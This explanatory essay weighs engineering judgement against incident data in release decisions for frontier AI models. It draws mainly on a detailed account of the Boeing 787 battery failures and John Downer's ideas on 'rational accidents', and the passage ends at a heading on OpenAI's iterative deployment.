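# Expert judgement and incident data in deciding whether new AI is safe to release

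## Two kinds of evidence about a new technology

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a company releases one, someone has to judge how likely it is to cause serious harm. Two kinds of evidence can inform that judgement: what specialists conclude from theory and tests, and what has happened when people used the system. New aircraft, reactors and drugs require the same judgement, which is hardest at release because nobody has used the new technology yet.

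When deciding whether to release a new model, a developer has test results but no history of the model's use. It can release the model to everyone, restrict who may use it and for what, or hold it back. Anthropic faced this choice in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study, compares two ways of releasing such a model. A public release gives it to attackers and defenders at once, while an early release to defenders leaves attackers one model generation behind. For Mythos Preview, releasing to defenders first was the better option in 95% of the simulated cases. However, this result depends on the size of the capability gap between the old and new models, which someone has to estimate before the new model has any users.

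There is little settled science on which to base such estimates. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus", which they attribute to the pace of technical change.

Engineering judgement is a specialist's conclusion about how a system will behave, based on theory, tests, analysis and experience of other systems. For example, a structural engineer might study the drawings for a balcony and conclude, before anyone has stood on it, that it will hold twenty people.

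Incident data are recorded failures, harms and near misses from a system's testing or use, such as a caretaker's log of every time the lift got stuck. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a roof tile landing on the pavement a second after someone has walked past. Reliability engineers investigate near misses as well as accidents because the same kind of event may cause harm next time.

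### Incidents, exposure and rates

Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. It might be miles for a car, flight hours for an airliner, or the number of tasks people give an AI model. A car that stays in a garage all year may have no breakdowns, but it also has almost no exposure. An operating record combines incident data with the exposure over which the incidents occurred, as in "one breakdown in 40,000 miles."

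A count of incidents doesn't show how often a system causes harm unless we also know how many tasks it has handled. Suppose chatbot A has 40 harmful incidents on file and chatbot B has 10. If A has handled 10 million tasks and B only 100,000, then A causes 4 incidents per million tasks and B causes 100. B has a quarter as many incidents on file, but its rate of harm per task is 25 times as high.

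Real incident counts are also hard to interpret. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company that files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, except Google's parent Alphabet. These two companies' systems may fail unusually often, but both companies also have enormous numbers of users, and the incident databases rely on media coverage, which favours large, English-speaking firms. The ranking alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

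In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue that a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. Only the last is a rate of harm. They suggest putting every question in a fixed form: among these subjects with this opportunity for harm, how many of these events occur per period? One of their examples is: among conversations in which US users seek a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many per year does the chatbot encourage such thoughts or fail to discourage them? This form requires the analyst to find the exposure (here, all such conversations) as well as the harm.

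Exposure data is sometimes easy to find. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses California's records of autonomous miles driven. But Mengesha and colleagues found that for most AI harms, usage figures do not exist or are not public.

On its release day, a model has had no uses and no incidents, so the developer can't calculate an incident rate for it. The developer can instead borrow a rate from a set of past cases, called a reference class, but has to choose which set to use. An insurer does this when pricing a policy for an 18-year-old who has never driven. It may use the claims of other 18-year-olds, of all new drivers, or of everyone in her town, and each choice gives a different premium.

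### How engineers state a safety target

Knowing the rate is only useful if we have a level to compare it with. Engineers state a safety target as an allowed probability of a given harm per unit of use, and the unit varies by industry. A former ExxonMobil engineer gives two examples in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI. Oil and gas companies measure risk per year, and the largest risk they routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. NASA measures risk per mission and accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew.

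Aviation counts per flight hour. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out the levels in FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers. Two of them matter here:

- A "hazardous" failure greatly reduces safety margins, overloads the crew so badly that they may make mistakes, or seriously injures or kills a small number of people other than the flight crew. Its probability should be on the order of 1 in 10 million flight hours or less.
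- A "catastrophic" failure kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its probability should be on the order of 1 in 1 billion flight hours or less.

The limit applies to each type of failure separately. The manufacturer calculates a failure's rate by predicting how many times it will happen over the whole life of every aircraft of that type, then dividing by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In a fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 3 million hours in total, a failure right at the hazardous limit would happen about once every three years. One at the catastrophic limit would happen about once in 330 years, which is much longer than the aircraft would be in service.

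Before the aircraft enters service, both numbers in that division are forecasts, not observations. The result is easy to mistake for an operating record because it has the same unit.

The limits are based on rough estimates. According to the FAA, British regulators derived them in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They assumed that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of these, which gave 1 in 10 million. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave 1 in 1 billion for each. The FAA has kept the resulting limit because aircraft designed under this guidance have turned out acceptably safe.

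It also warns manufacturers that calculations are meant to complement engineering judgement, not replace it. A calculated probability of 1 in 1 billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The design must not allow any single fault to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks the fault is.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a further reason for caution. Any safety assessment contains a judgement of how safe the system is and a judgement of how confident the assessor is in that estimate. The assessor's confidence comes from expert judgement even when the estimate is calculated. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a failure has a probability of 1 in 1 billion per hour, and that if she is wrong the true figure is 1 in 100,000. The overall probability is then about 5% of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 2 million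 per hour, which is 500 times her estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that she is wrong.

### Degrees of novelty

How likely an expert is to be wrong depends a good deal on how new the system is, and newness is a matter of degree. The FAA treats a system as conventional if its function, technology and intended use all closely match those of systems already approved and in common use. A design can differ on one of these points or on all three.

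The mildest case is a new component in a familiar machine. *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, a paper by McCormick, Graydon and colleagues written mostly by NASA engineers, gives the example of the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787 Dreamliner. Boeing expected the batteries to vent about once in 10 million flight hours, but investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that they did so twice within 52,000. Nearly everything around the battery was well understood. McCormick and colleagues think battery failures are a tractable kind of surprise, because investigators can work out the physics behind them and engineers can then design against them.

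A new kind of machine is harder to assess. One example is the electric air taxi, which takes off on several rotors and may fly low over cities in large numbers. A human pilot can't directly control the rotor speeds in hover, so there may be no manual fallback if the digital controls go wrong. Motors, batteries and flight software have each been used before, but there is no record of how they perform together in this machine. Many aviation accidents have come from such interactions, as when one failed part wrecks another that was supposed to be independent, or the control software does something that the pilots don't understand. However, the control software can still be read and checked because people wrote it.

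Engineers normally verify software by understanding how it works in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby say this is seldom feasible for behaviour that a system has learned from data, so developers test the system from the outside instead, for instance by having people try to provoke failures. They think such tests give very low confidence. It is also hard to know what to test for. Traditional safety work starts from a full list of hazards, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls such a list infeasible for AI, because developers discover new capabilities and risks only once they test the system in conditions close to real use. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current tests often fail to predict how models perform in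 the real world.

McCormick and colleagues seem to overstate the uncertainty when they write that with AI "we simply have no basis for making any meaningful predictions". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, sort systems by whether they exist, whether anyone can observe them and whether anyone can test them. Even at the far end of their scale, with a superintelligence that nobody has built and that has no predecessors, they find some evidence in analogies, the historical rates of comparable transitions and theoretical argument. They call this evidence weak and contested, "but not absent".

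Developers can run a finished frontier model as often as they like, and earlier models have had a great many users. But there is no theory good enough to predict from test results how the model will behave in the world. By contrast, nobody can test a bridge before it is built, but engineers can explain nearly everything about how it will behave.

### How the two kinds of evidence mix

So far judgement and records have looked like rivals. In practice each contains a lot of the other.

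Much of what experienced engineers know comes from past incidents. McCormick and colleagues describe the standard precautions in aircraft design as little more than "cumulative scar tissue". For example, engineers did not know they had to consider ice and water separately when certifying an engine until an airliner lost thrust in both engines after taking in ice. An engineer who raises the question today is using judgement, but she would not have thought to raise it without the incident. McCormick and colleagues also point out that methods for finding hazards, which consist largely of asking "what if?" about each part of a design, can't reveal a danger that none of the analysts can imagine.

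Using records also requires judgement. The FAA lets a manufacturer rely on the service history of a similar system if the manufacturer identifies the differences and explains why the history still applies. No formula determines which differences matter. Boeing based its estimate for the 787 battery on the failure records of similar lithium-ion batteries, and the Japan Transport Safety Board later judged this calculation "probably inappropriate". The mistake may have been the choice of batteries for comparison.

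For novel systems without adequate data, the FAA describes a compromise in which the manufacturer builds extra caution into the analysis or the design and may relax it later if experience in service justifies it. Decisions therefore rest on judgement at first and gradually come to rest on the service record. This works when early failures are survivable and the system stays the same long enough to build up a record. Whether frontier AI meets either condition is open to dispute.

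Almost every safety decision uses both kinds of evidence, so people mostly disagree about which should settle the decision when the two conflict or one is missing. There are four main views. Some think the operating record should settle it, because a measured failure rate does not depend on how confident anyone felt beforehand. Others would rely on engineering judgement, set out in a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), because for the worst harms an operating record comes too late. Advocates of staged release want developers to start with a limited group or use and expand only if the results are acceptable. A fourth group would withhold release until the developer can show that the system is safe. The engineer writing for MIRI says mature industries treat operations that could end in catastrophe this way.

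## What was predicted for the Dreamliner battery and what happened

Boeing's 787 carries two identical lithium-ion batteries. The main battery, near the front, provides backup power. The other starts the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine in the tail that can generate electricity when the main engines are off. In January 2013, an APU battery and a main battery failed on different aircraft, nine days apart. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the Japan Transport Safety Board then reviewed the certification documents. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) covers the first failure, in Boston, and the Japanese board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) covers the second, over Japan. Together, the reports show what the engineers predicted and why.

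### How a lithium-ion cell fails

Each 787 battery weighs 28 kg and contains eight cells, which are steel cans about the size of a thick hardback book. Each can holds three flattened rolls, made of a layer of copper foil and a layer of aluminium foil with a thin plastic film between them. The film stops the foils from touching but lets a flammable liquid, the electrolyte, carry charge between them.

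If the film fails, the foils touch and the cell has an internal short circuit. Current rushes through the point of contact and heats it. When Underwriters Laboratories, a testing company working for the NTSB, shorted one roll in a 787 cell, the cell reached about 65°C after 5 seconds and 260°C after 27 seconds. By then the heat had also ruined the other two rolls. Rising pressure bursts a disc in the side of the can, and smoke and hot electrolyte escape, which engineers call venting.

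Thermal runaway begins when a cell gets so hot that its internal reactions produce heat faster than the cell can lose it. The cell then keeps heating itself, and may heat its neighbour until the neighbour fails too. A single failed cell gives off smoke, but eight failing in succession release far more heat and may start a fire. According to FlightGlobal, the 787's type of cell also releases oxygen when it badly overheats, which makes a fire burn longer and more intensely.

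### The FAA's nine special conditions

Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries in the 787, which then looked likely to be the first large airliner with them permanently installed. The FAA decided that its battery rules did not adequately cover the ways these batteries fail. In such cases it can write special conditions, which are extra rules for one aircraft, meant to make a novel feature as safe as the ordinary rules would.

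Aviation had little experience with lithium-ion batteries, so the FAA drew on other industries in a March 2006 paper. Makers of phones and electric vehicles had had trouble with overcharging, draining batteries too far and flammable electrolyte. The FAA also noted that lithium-ion batteries were significantly more prone than older types to internal failures that end in thermal runaway.

It issued nine special conditions in September 2007. The battery had to:

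1. keep its cells at safe temperatures and pressures
2. prevent any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure
3. not let explosive or toxic gases build up
4. meet the existing fire rules for flammable fluids
5. not leak fluids or gases that could seriously damage the structure or wiring around it
6. not endanger the structure or essential systems with the heat of a short circuit
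7. control its charging automatically and disconnect if it overheated or failed
8. warn the crew if its charge was too low
9. come with maintenance instructions.

The Japan Transport Safety Board points out that the FAA had already set these same conditions for the emergency-lighting batteries on the Airbus A380, although the two aircraft's batteries differed in capacity and layout.

Read literally, the second condition rules out what happened in 2013. But FAA and Boeing representatives told a hearing in April 2013 that they had applied it only to failures that produced both smoke and fire, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* letter to the FAA (2014). They had also believed that only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. The engineers' beliefs about how cells fail thus led them to apply the rule more narrowly than it was written.

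### Where the 1 in 10 million came from

Boeing hired the French company Thales to design this part of the electrical system, and Thales hired GS Yuasa, a Japanese manufacturer, to make the battery. GS Yuasa's analysis of how its cells might fail fed into the safety assessment that Boeing completed in September 2009.

Boeing identified two hazards. It classed venting with fire as catastrophic, which meant it could occur no more than once in 1 billion flight hours, and venting without fire as hazardous, which meant no more than once in 10 million. It concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire. When GS Yuasa deliberately overcharged a cell until it vented, a flame like a blowtorch burned through the battery box. Boeing therefore required protections to limit overcharging to once in 1 billion flight hours. It judged that the other causes it had identified, including internal short circuits,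 could lead only to venting without fire.

Press reports have sometimes confused the two figures. The 1 in 1 billion figure was a design target for overcharging, and investigators found no sign that overcharging caused either failure in 2013. The failures contradicted Boeing's predicted rate of 1 in 10 million for venting from any cause.

GS Yuasa had no service record for the new cell, so it borrowed one. It had made about 14,000 large industrial cells with a similar structure and manufacturing process, and it had received no reports of any of them failing. Zero failures don't prove that the failure rate is zero, so GS Yuasa used a standard formula to estimate how high the rate might be. For a record with no failures, the formula is:

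rate = −ln(1 − confidence) ÷ exposure

GS Yuasa chose a confidence level of 60%, which gives an estimated failure rate of 0.92 divided by the exposure, and then adjusted the estimate for the size of the cell. That confidence level is low, because even if the true rate were as high as the estimate, there would be a 40% chance of seeing no failures.

The Japan Transport Safety Board thought GS Yuasa should have used a confidence level of 90% or 95%. At 95% the formula gives 3.0 divided by the exposure, so the estimate would have been about three times as high, or roughly 1 in 3 million flight hours. But the board put the actual rate at the time of the second failure at about 1 in 25,000, 400 times what Boeing predicted, so a stricter confidence level would have closed very little of the gap.

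The choice of cells for comparison matters more. GS Yuasa argued that a cell's failure rate depends mainly on its mechanical design and manufacture. The two cells' chemistry differed somewhat, but GS Yuasa thought this could only affect how severe a failure was, not how likely. The NTSB accepted that the method was normal industry practice for parts that work under similar stresses, but it found no documented comparison of the two cells' environments or duty cycles (the pattern of charging, discharging and resting).

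There were reasons to expect an airliner battery to perform differently from an industrial one. An airliner battery goes through changes of altitude on every flight, and the APU battery also has to deliver a huge current for a short time. When Underwriters Laboratories simulated repeated APU starts, one cell's rivets reached 157°C, hot enough to melt the plastic film. France's accident investigation bureau, which Thales advised, objected that the test drew more power than the battery's specification allowed, while the NTSB said that the test had stayed within the design requirement. Whoever was right, the question should have been debated before certification, and there is no record that it was.

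### One nail test

The estimate of how often a cell would vent did not cover what would happen next. Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa believed that a cell with an internal short circuit would vent some smoke, which the aircraft's ventilation could handle, and that the cells around it would survive.

The main evidence was a single test in November 2006. GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a fully charged battery to create a short circuit. The cell vented smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent. The three companies later said that they had run other nail tests on batteries but had no documentation to give the NTSB.

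The test differed from real service in several ways. The battery was an early version with a different arrangement of vent discs. GS Yuasa ran the test at roughly the temperature of the electronics bay in flight, although the battery was supposed to be safe up to 70°C. The battery case also lacked the electrical ground it would have on the aircraft. GS Yuasa ran the documented test only once, so the result might have been luck.

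Based on this test and the industrial cells' record, Boeing proposed leaving an internal short-circuit test out of the certification programme, and the FAA agreed.

Boeing had taken the 70°C limit from the nickel-cadmium batteries on its other aircraft. In later tests for the NTSB, cells from the 787's battery began to heat themselves at 62°C, within the range that was supposed to be safe. The French bureau disputed this result too, arguing that the instrument could not reliably detect such slow heating and that the real threshold was 85°C.

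### Two warnings during development

The battery failed twice in testing before the 787 entered service, and the FAA knew about both events.

On 6 November 2006, a development battery caught fire while being charged for a test at Securaplane, the company designing the charger. Investigators found that the battery had gone into thermal runaway. They never established the cause, but suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging of at least one other cell. GS Yuasa and Thales responded by adding a switch and a circuit card to cut off charging if something went wrong.

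On 7 July 2009, an APU battery vented during a test of the whole electrical system. Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa concluded that one cell had probably gone into thermal runaway because of an internal short circuit, after the test had repeatedly drained the battery too far and then recharged it at a high rate. This time the companies changed the electronics so that a battery drained too far could not recharge, and the main battery could charge only from its own charger.

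Both times, the engineers suspected an internal short circuit and fixed the charging that seemed to have led to it. These were sensible repairs, but they protect only against short circuits that come from bad charging, not those with other causes, such as a stray piece of metal or a flaw in the foil.

The 2009 event also gave false reassurance, because only one cell had vented. At the 2013 hearing, a Boeing representative listed this among the evidence that failures did not spread. The NTSB rejected that interpretation because nobody had designed the test to examine what makes a failure spread. The event could be read as a warning that cells develop short circuits or as evidence that the damage stays within one cell, and the assessment depended on the second reading being right.

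The NTSB notes that lithium-ion batteries in phones and computers were already developing internal short circuits, causing some to overheat or explode. Those cells were far smaller than the 787's, so they were not an obvious match either. But an engineer who had started from them, rather than from 14,000 industrial cells with no reported failures, would probably have worried more about short circuits.

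### Why the reviewers missed the gap

The FAA delegates part of its certification work to approved Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, who can examine tests and documents and make findings on its behalf. Only the FAA can certify the aircraft. FAA engineers also reviewed the battery assessment and missed the problem, so delegation alone does not explain the failure.

According to the NTSB, the crucial assumption was hard to find. The assessment depended on a failed cell not igniting its neighbours, but Boeing had neither stated this assumption nor given reasons for it. Boeing didn't consider that a failure might spread, so its battery specification didn't say how the battery must perform with one cell in thermal runaway. Without that requirement, reviewers had nothing to prompt them to ask for a test.

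The paperwork also didn't connect each special condition to the relevant hazards, assumptions, requirements and tests. If it had, a reviewer could have started from the second condition, which forbade uncontrolled heating, and seen that no test showed the battery met it after an internal short. The NTSB also reviewed the available minutes of monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA and found no discussion of whether a failure could spread in this way.

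Boeing said it had followed a draft of the FAA's guidance on safety assessments. Under that draft, manufacturers were supposed to justify their assumptions or add the extra caution that the FAA advises when data are inadequate. Boeing did neither, and it was the reviewers' job to notice.

The factory also received little oversight. Thales audited GS Yuasa twice, but neither Boeing nor the FAA did before the first failure. The FAA had classed the battery as a redundant system rather than a critical one, so its automated process for choosing which suppliers to inspect never selected GS Yuasa. When NTSB staff visited after the Boston fire, they saw workers flattening the rolls by hand, which wrinkled the foil, and welding close to open cells, which could let metal particles in. GS Yuasa's scanner could not reliably detect either defect.

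In its letter to the FAA, the NTSB recommended appointing a panel of independent experts early in the certification of any new technology. Such a panel would help catch problems that a company and its regulator both overlook, although outside experts can't question an assumption that nobody shows them.

### The failures of January 2013

On 7 January 2013, a Japan Airlines 787 was parked at a gate in Boston after a flight from Tokyo. The airline had owned it for 18 days. After the passengers and crew had left, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin. A mechanic opened the rear electronics bay and found the auxiliary power unit (APU) battery smoking heavily, with two small flames at its connector. He could not put out the fire with an extinguisher. Firefighters took about 1 hour and 40 minutes to bring it under control, and one of them suffered a minor burn.

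All eight cells had gone into thermal runaway. The ventilation that Boeing was counting on to remove the battery's smoke also did not work properly. The APU was the aircraft's only source of power at the time, and when its battery failed, it shut down and the ventilation valves lost electricity.

Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 carrying 137 people was climbing through 32,000 feet over Japan when the pilots received a battery warning and noticed a strange smell. They landed at Takamatsu 20 minutes later and evacuated everyone by the emergency slides. Four passengers had minor injuries. The main battery was wrecked, but the Japan Transport Safety Board said it had not caused a fire.

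At that point, the 50 aircraft in service had flown a total of 51,662 hours. The two Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s that day, and the FAA grounded the American ones within hours. Other regulators followed. The aircraft stayed on the ground until late April.

### What later tests found

Both boards repeated the nail test under different conditions. The results are below, along with GS Yuasa's original test.

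| Test | Battery temperature | Grounded? | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | Close to that of the bay in flight | No | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board, 2013 | 30°C | No | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board, 2013 | 30°C | Yes | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board, 2013 | 70°C | Yes | Yes |
| NTSB, 2014 | 11–14°C | Yes | No |
| NTSB, 2014 | 70°C | No | Yes |

When the battery was both cool and ungrounded, as in 2006, only the punctured cell failed. When it was hot, grounded or both, the failure spread in three of four tests. The Japanese board thinks grounding matters because a swollen cell can touch the battery's metal frame. If the case is grounded, a large current then flows through the point of contact, and the arcing heats the neighbouring cells. In the NTSB's cool, grounded test, however, there was arcing but the failure did not spread.

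Six tests are too few to estimate how often a failure would spread, and sparks from the test equipment caused some of the flames the Japanese investigators saw. But the tests show that whether a failure spread depended on conditions GS Yuasa had left out. More tests like the one in 2006 might well have given the same reassuring result.

Neither board found out why the cells had shorted, partly because the heat had destroyed the evidence. Possible causes included metal particles, damaged film and deposits of lithium, which can form when a battery charges in the cold. In its comments on the NTSB's findings, the French bureau called the short circuit only a "way point" in the chain of events. It wanted the NTSB to state in its official list of findings that nobody had identified the root cause.

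### Two separate mistakes

The 1 in 10 million figure came from data, namely GS Yuasa's operating record of thousands of cells. The mistake was to apply that record to a new use because the cells seemed similar, without testing whether they were similar in the ways that mattered.

The belief that a failure would stay in one cell was a separate mistake, about how severe a failure would be rather than how often one would happen. It was based on a single documented test and the engineers' interpretation of it.

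Boeing underestimated both how often the battery would fail and how severe a failure would be. If it had been wrong only about frequency, two 787s would still have had battery failures in the first 52,000 hours, but in each case one cell would have smoked and the other seven would have survived. The failure rate would have been far above the limit for a hazardous failure, but the failures would have been much less dangerous. If Boeing had been wrong only about severity, failures that could spread and start a fire would have happened about once in 10 million hours, 100 times the limit for a catastrophic event. The fleet might have flown for years before anyone discovered the error, and the first failure might have happened over an ocean.

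The mistake about severity was probably more dangerous than the mistake about frequency, and it came to light so early because the battery failed far more often than predicted. An operating record can correct a frequency estimate that far off fairly quickly, but it reveals a mistake about severity only after the failure has happened.

### Limiting the harm if an assumption is wrong

ARP 4754, an aerospace guideline quoted by the NTSB, suggests another way Boeing could have handled its uncertainty. When an assumption would be dangerous if wrong, the manufacturer can show that the design would limit the resulting harm. For the battery, this would have meant working out what would happen if all eight cells failed, and designing for that case.

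This is what Boeing did in 2013. The redesign had three layers of protection:

- To make cells less likely to fail, Boeing lowered the charging voltage, improved the drainage inside the battery and tightened manufacturing and testing.
- To stop a failure from spreading, it added insulation between the cells and between the cells and the case.
- To protect the aircraft if a failure spread anyway, it put the whole battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a titanium duct that carries smoke and gas outside.

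According to FlightGlobal, the aim was to stop a venting cell from doing further harm to the aircraft or the people on it, not to guarantee that the battery would never fail. The enclosure went beyond what the FAA's special conditions required.

Boeing designed, tested and installed all this in a few months without knowing why the cells had shorted. It could do this because the enclosure limits the harm from a battery failure, which doesn't depend on the failure rate being 1 in 10 million or on anyone having thought of every cause. Engineers still have to judge the worst that the battery can do, but that is much easier than predicting how often or why it will fail, since a battery holds a limited amount of energy and they can set one on fire to see what happens. Boeing tested the enclosure by forcing batteries to vent inside it.

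### The redesigned battery's record

The first known test in service came a year later. On 14 January 2014, a technician in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport saw white smoke outside the cockpit. One cell of the main battery had vented. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) states that the cell next to it had some heat damage but still worked, and that the battery could have supplied the voltage needed to continue a flight. The enclosure had caught the electrolyte, and nothing around it was damaged.

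Boeing said the improvements "appear to have worked as designed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing probing Japan Airlines' battery issue on 787 Dreamliner* (2014). The Japanese officials mostly agreed, but pointed out that only the second and third layers had worked. The first was supposed to prevent a cell from overheating, but one had overheated. The officials couldn't find the cause, and they asked Boeing to improve the battery again. At Narita, the enclosure had to contain only one failed cell, not eight.

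By then the fleet had flown about 250,000 hours, roughly 200,000 of them since the second event. One failure in 200,000 hours is still about 50 times the rate Boeing originally predicted, although a single failure is not enough to establish a rate. The Japan Transport Safety Board told the FAA to review the estimate and, if necessary, the safety assessment that relied on it.

Two months after Narita, a joint FAA and Boeing team that had reviewed the whole aircraft concluded that the 787 "was soundly designed" and "met its intended safety level", and that both organisations had effective ways to find and correct problems. It also recommended closer control of suppliers. Eight months later the NTSB blamed the Boston fire on Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and on the FAA's failure to notice. Both conclusions can be true, since a sound aircraft can contain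 one bad component. But Boeing had designed the aircraft and the FAA had approved it, so I would give their joint verdict less weight than the NTSB's.

The record after that is patchy. A Qatar Airways 787 later had a battery failure, but Gizmodo Australia reported that nobody had notified the Japanese board and that Boeing was not obliged to. When the journalist Christine Negroni asked how officials knew that the enclosure had worked, she was told that Boeing had looked into it. In November 2017 a battery on a United Airlines 787 overheated on the way into Paris. According to *The 787 battery incident you probably didn’t hear about*, the NTSB apparently treated this as a non-reportable event and did not investigate.

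An anonymous contributor to *Lithium Batteries*, a thread on a pilots' forum, says that there have been "a handful" of single-cell failures in about 30 million flight hours since the redesign, and that none has spread. This is weak evidence, but it fits the publicly known failures. If Narita, Qatar and Paris were the only ones, the rate would be one per 10 million flight hours, the same as Boeing originally predicted, though the battery has changed considerably since then. Any unreported failures would make the true rate higher.

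## The case for letting the operating record decide

Two failures in service revealed a danger in the Boeing 787's battery that years of analysis had missed. People who would let the operating record decide think this is usually how engineers learn the ways a new system can fail. They regard a forecast about an untried system as an opinion until people use the system, because use brings out failures that nobody thought to look for.

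The sociologist John Downer, who writes about airliners and nuclear reactors, has made the most detailed case for this view in several papers and his book *Rational Accidents*. He argues that nobody should be able to know, before an airliner enters service, that it is as reliable as regulators require. Yet predictions of airliners' reliability have mostly been right.

### Why tests fall short

An army can work out how reliable a rifle is by counting how often rifles of that type have jammed. Regulators need a reliability figure for an airliner before it has carried any passengers, and that figure must be extremely high. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) points out that a single test unit would have to run without failing for more than 114,000 years to complete a billion hours.

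Engineers therefore test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole. Suppose tests show that a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, and the aircraft carries two of them but needs only one. The chance of losing both is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million, but only if the two parts fail independently. Birds fly in flocks, so an aircraft that loses one engine to a bird is more likely than usual to lose another, and an engine that explodes can damage the one beside it. No practical test could confirm independence at the level of 1 in 100 million, so engineers have to judge it.

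A test also has to resemble real use in every way that matters, and nobody has a complete list of those ways. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. For example, engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into a jet engine to check whether it can survive sucking them in. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but people still argue about which species to fire, how many and how fast. GS Yuasa's nail test on an ungrounded battery had the same problem.

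These doubts are minor for most products, but they matter more as the reliability target rises. Downer calls this rise the "march of nines" in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. To get from one failure in 10,000 hours to one in 100,000, engineers have to anticipate conditions that are ten times rarer, and the same again for each further step. At one failure in a billion hours, they have to consider coincidences that a car designer could sensibly ignore.

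### Epistemic accidents

In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), Downer uses the term "epistemic accident" for a failure caused by a false belief that experts had good reasons to hold. More recently he has called these "rational accidents".

One of his examples is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 whose fuselage tore open over Hawaii in 1988. Boeing had pressurised and depressurised a section of 737 fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of cycles in the aircraft's planned life, without producing a major crack. But that section was new, well made and dry. The Aloha aircraft was almost 20 years old and flew in salty air, and water had seeped into gaps where its metal sheets had not bonded properly, a combination of conditions Boeing had never tested. Tiny cracks between the rivets joined into a very long crack.

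An older theory, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, attributes some accidents to freak coincidences of small faults, such as a stuck valve and a broken warning light. Engineers learn little from these accidents because the same coincidence will probably never happen again. But an epistemic accident is likely to recur until someone corrects the false belief that caused it. In the 1950s, two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up because of stress at the corners of their windows that pressure tests had failed to reveal. Designers have rounded airliner windows ever since.

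The 787 battery only partly fits Downer's definition, because the engineers had little evidence for their belief that a failure would stay in one cell. Better engineering might have caught the mistake. Downer claims that some mistakes would survive even very good engineering, and Aloha is a stronger example of that.

### How airliners became reliable anyway

Downer's solution to the puzzle is that regulators look at how earlier airliners have performed, satisfy themselves that the changes won't make things worse, and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones. He calls this process "actuarial more than it is predictive," although the regulators' paperwork suggests that they predict reliability from tests.

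This depends on a long service record, but also on what the industry does with it. Investigators sometimes spend years recovering wreckage from the ocean floor to find out why an aircraft failed. Manufacturers keep their designs stable so the lessons still apply to the next model. They waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners, even though both save fuel by reducing weight.

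Downer's argument therefore supports using the record of a very similar machine doing a very similar job. GS Yuasa's industrial cells would not qualify.

### What this means for a radical design

Concorde is Downer's test case. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners, which required a new wing shape, unusual landing gear and heat-resistant alloys, so the record of ordinary airliners was of little use in judging its safety.

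Concorde had one fatal crash in 27 years, but only 14 of the aircraft entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in total. Downer concludes that Concorde was roughly ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. One crash is not enough to estimate a rate with any precision, and there were too few flights in the 24 years before it to show that the aircraft was safe.

Reactors have the same problem, since only about 400 were operating in 2011 and their designs vary far more than those of airliners. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how much the failed reactors differed from others. Downer replies that if a reactor's accidents are not evidence about reactors of other designs, its years without accidents are not evidence about them either.

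So anyone who builds a radically new machine has to start learning almost from the beginning. They should also expect it to fail more often than they calculated, because the calculation covers only the failures someone has thought of.

Downer says regulators should have refused to approve Concorde. He does not conclude that they should release a machine and see what happens. For reactors, he suggests studying what a meltdown would do and preparing for one. American officials did study this in 1957, but stopped after a 1975 report calculated that major accidents were too improbable to consider. Boeing likewise prepared for battery failures by enclosing the battery in steel.

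### OpenAI's iterative deployment

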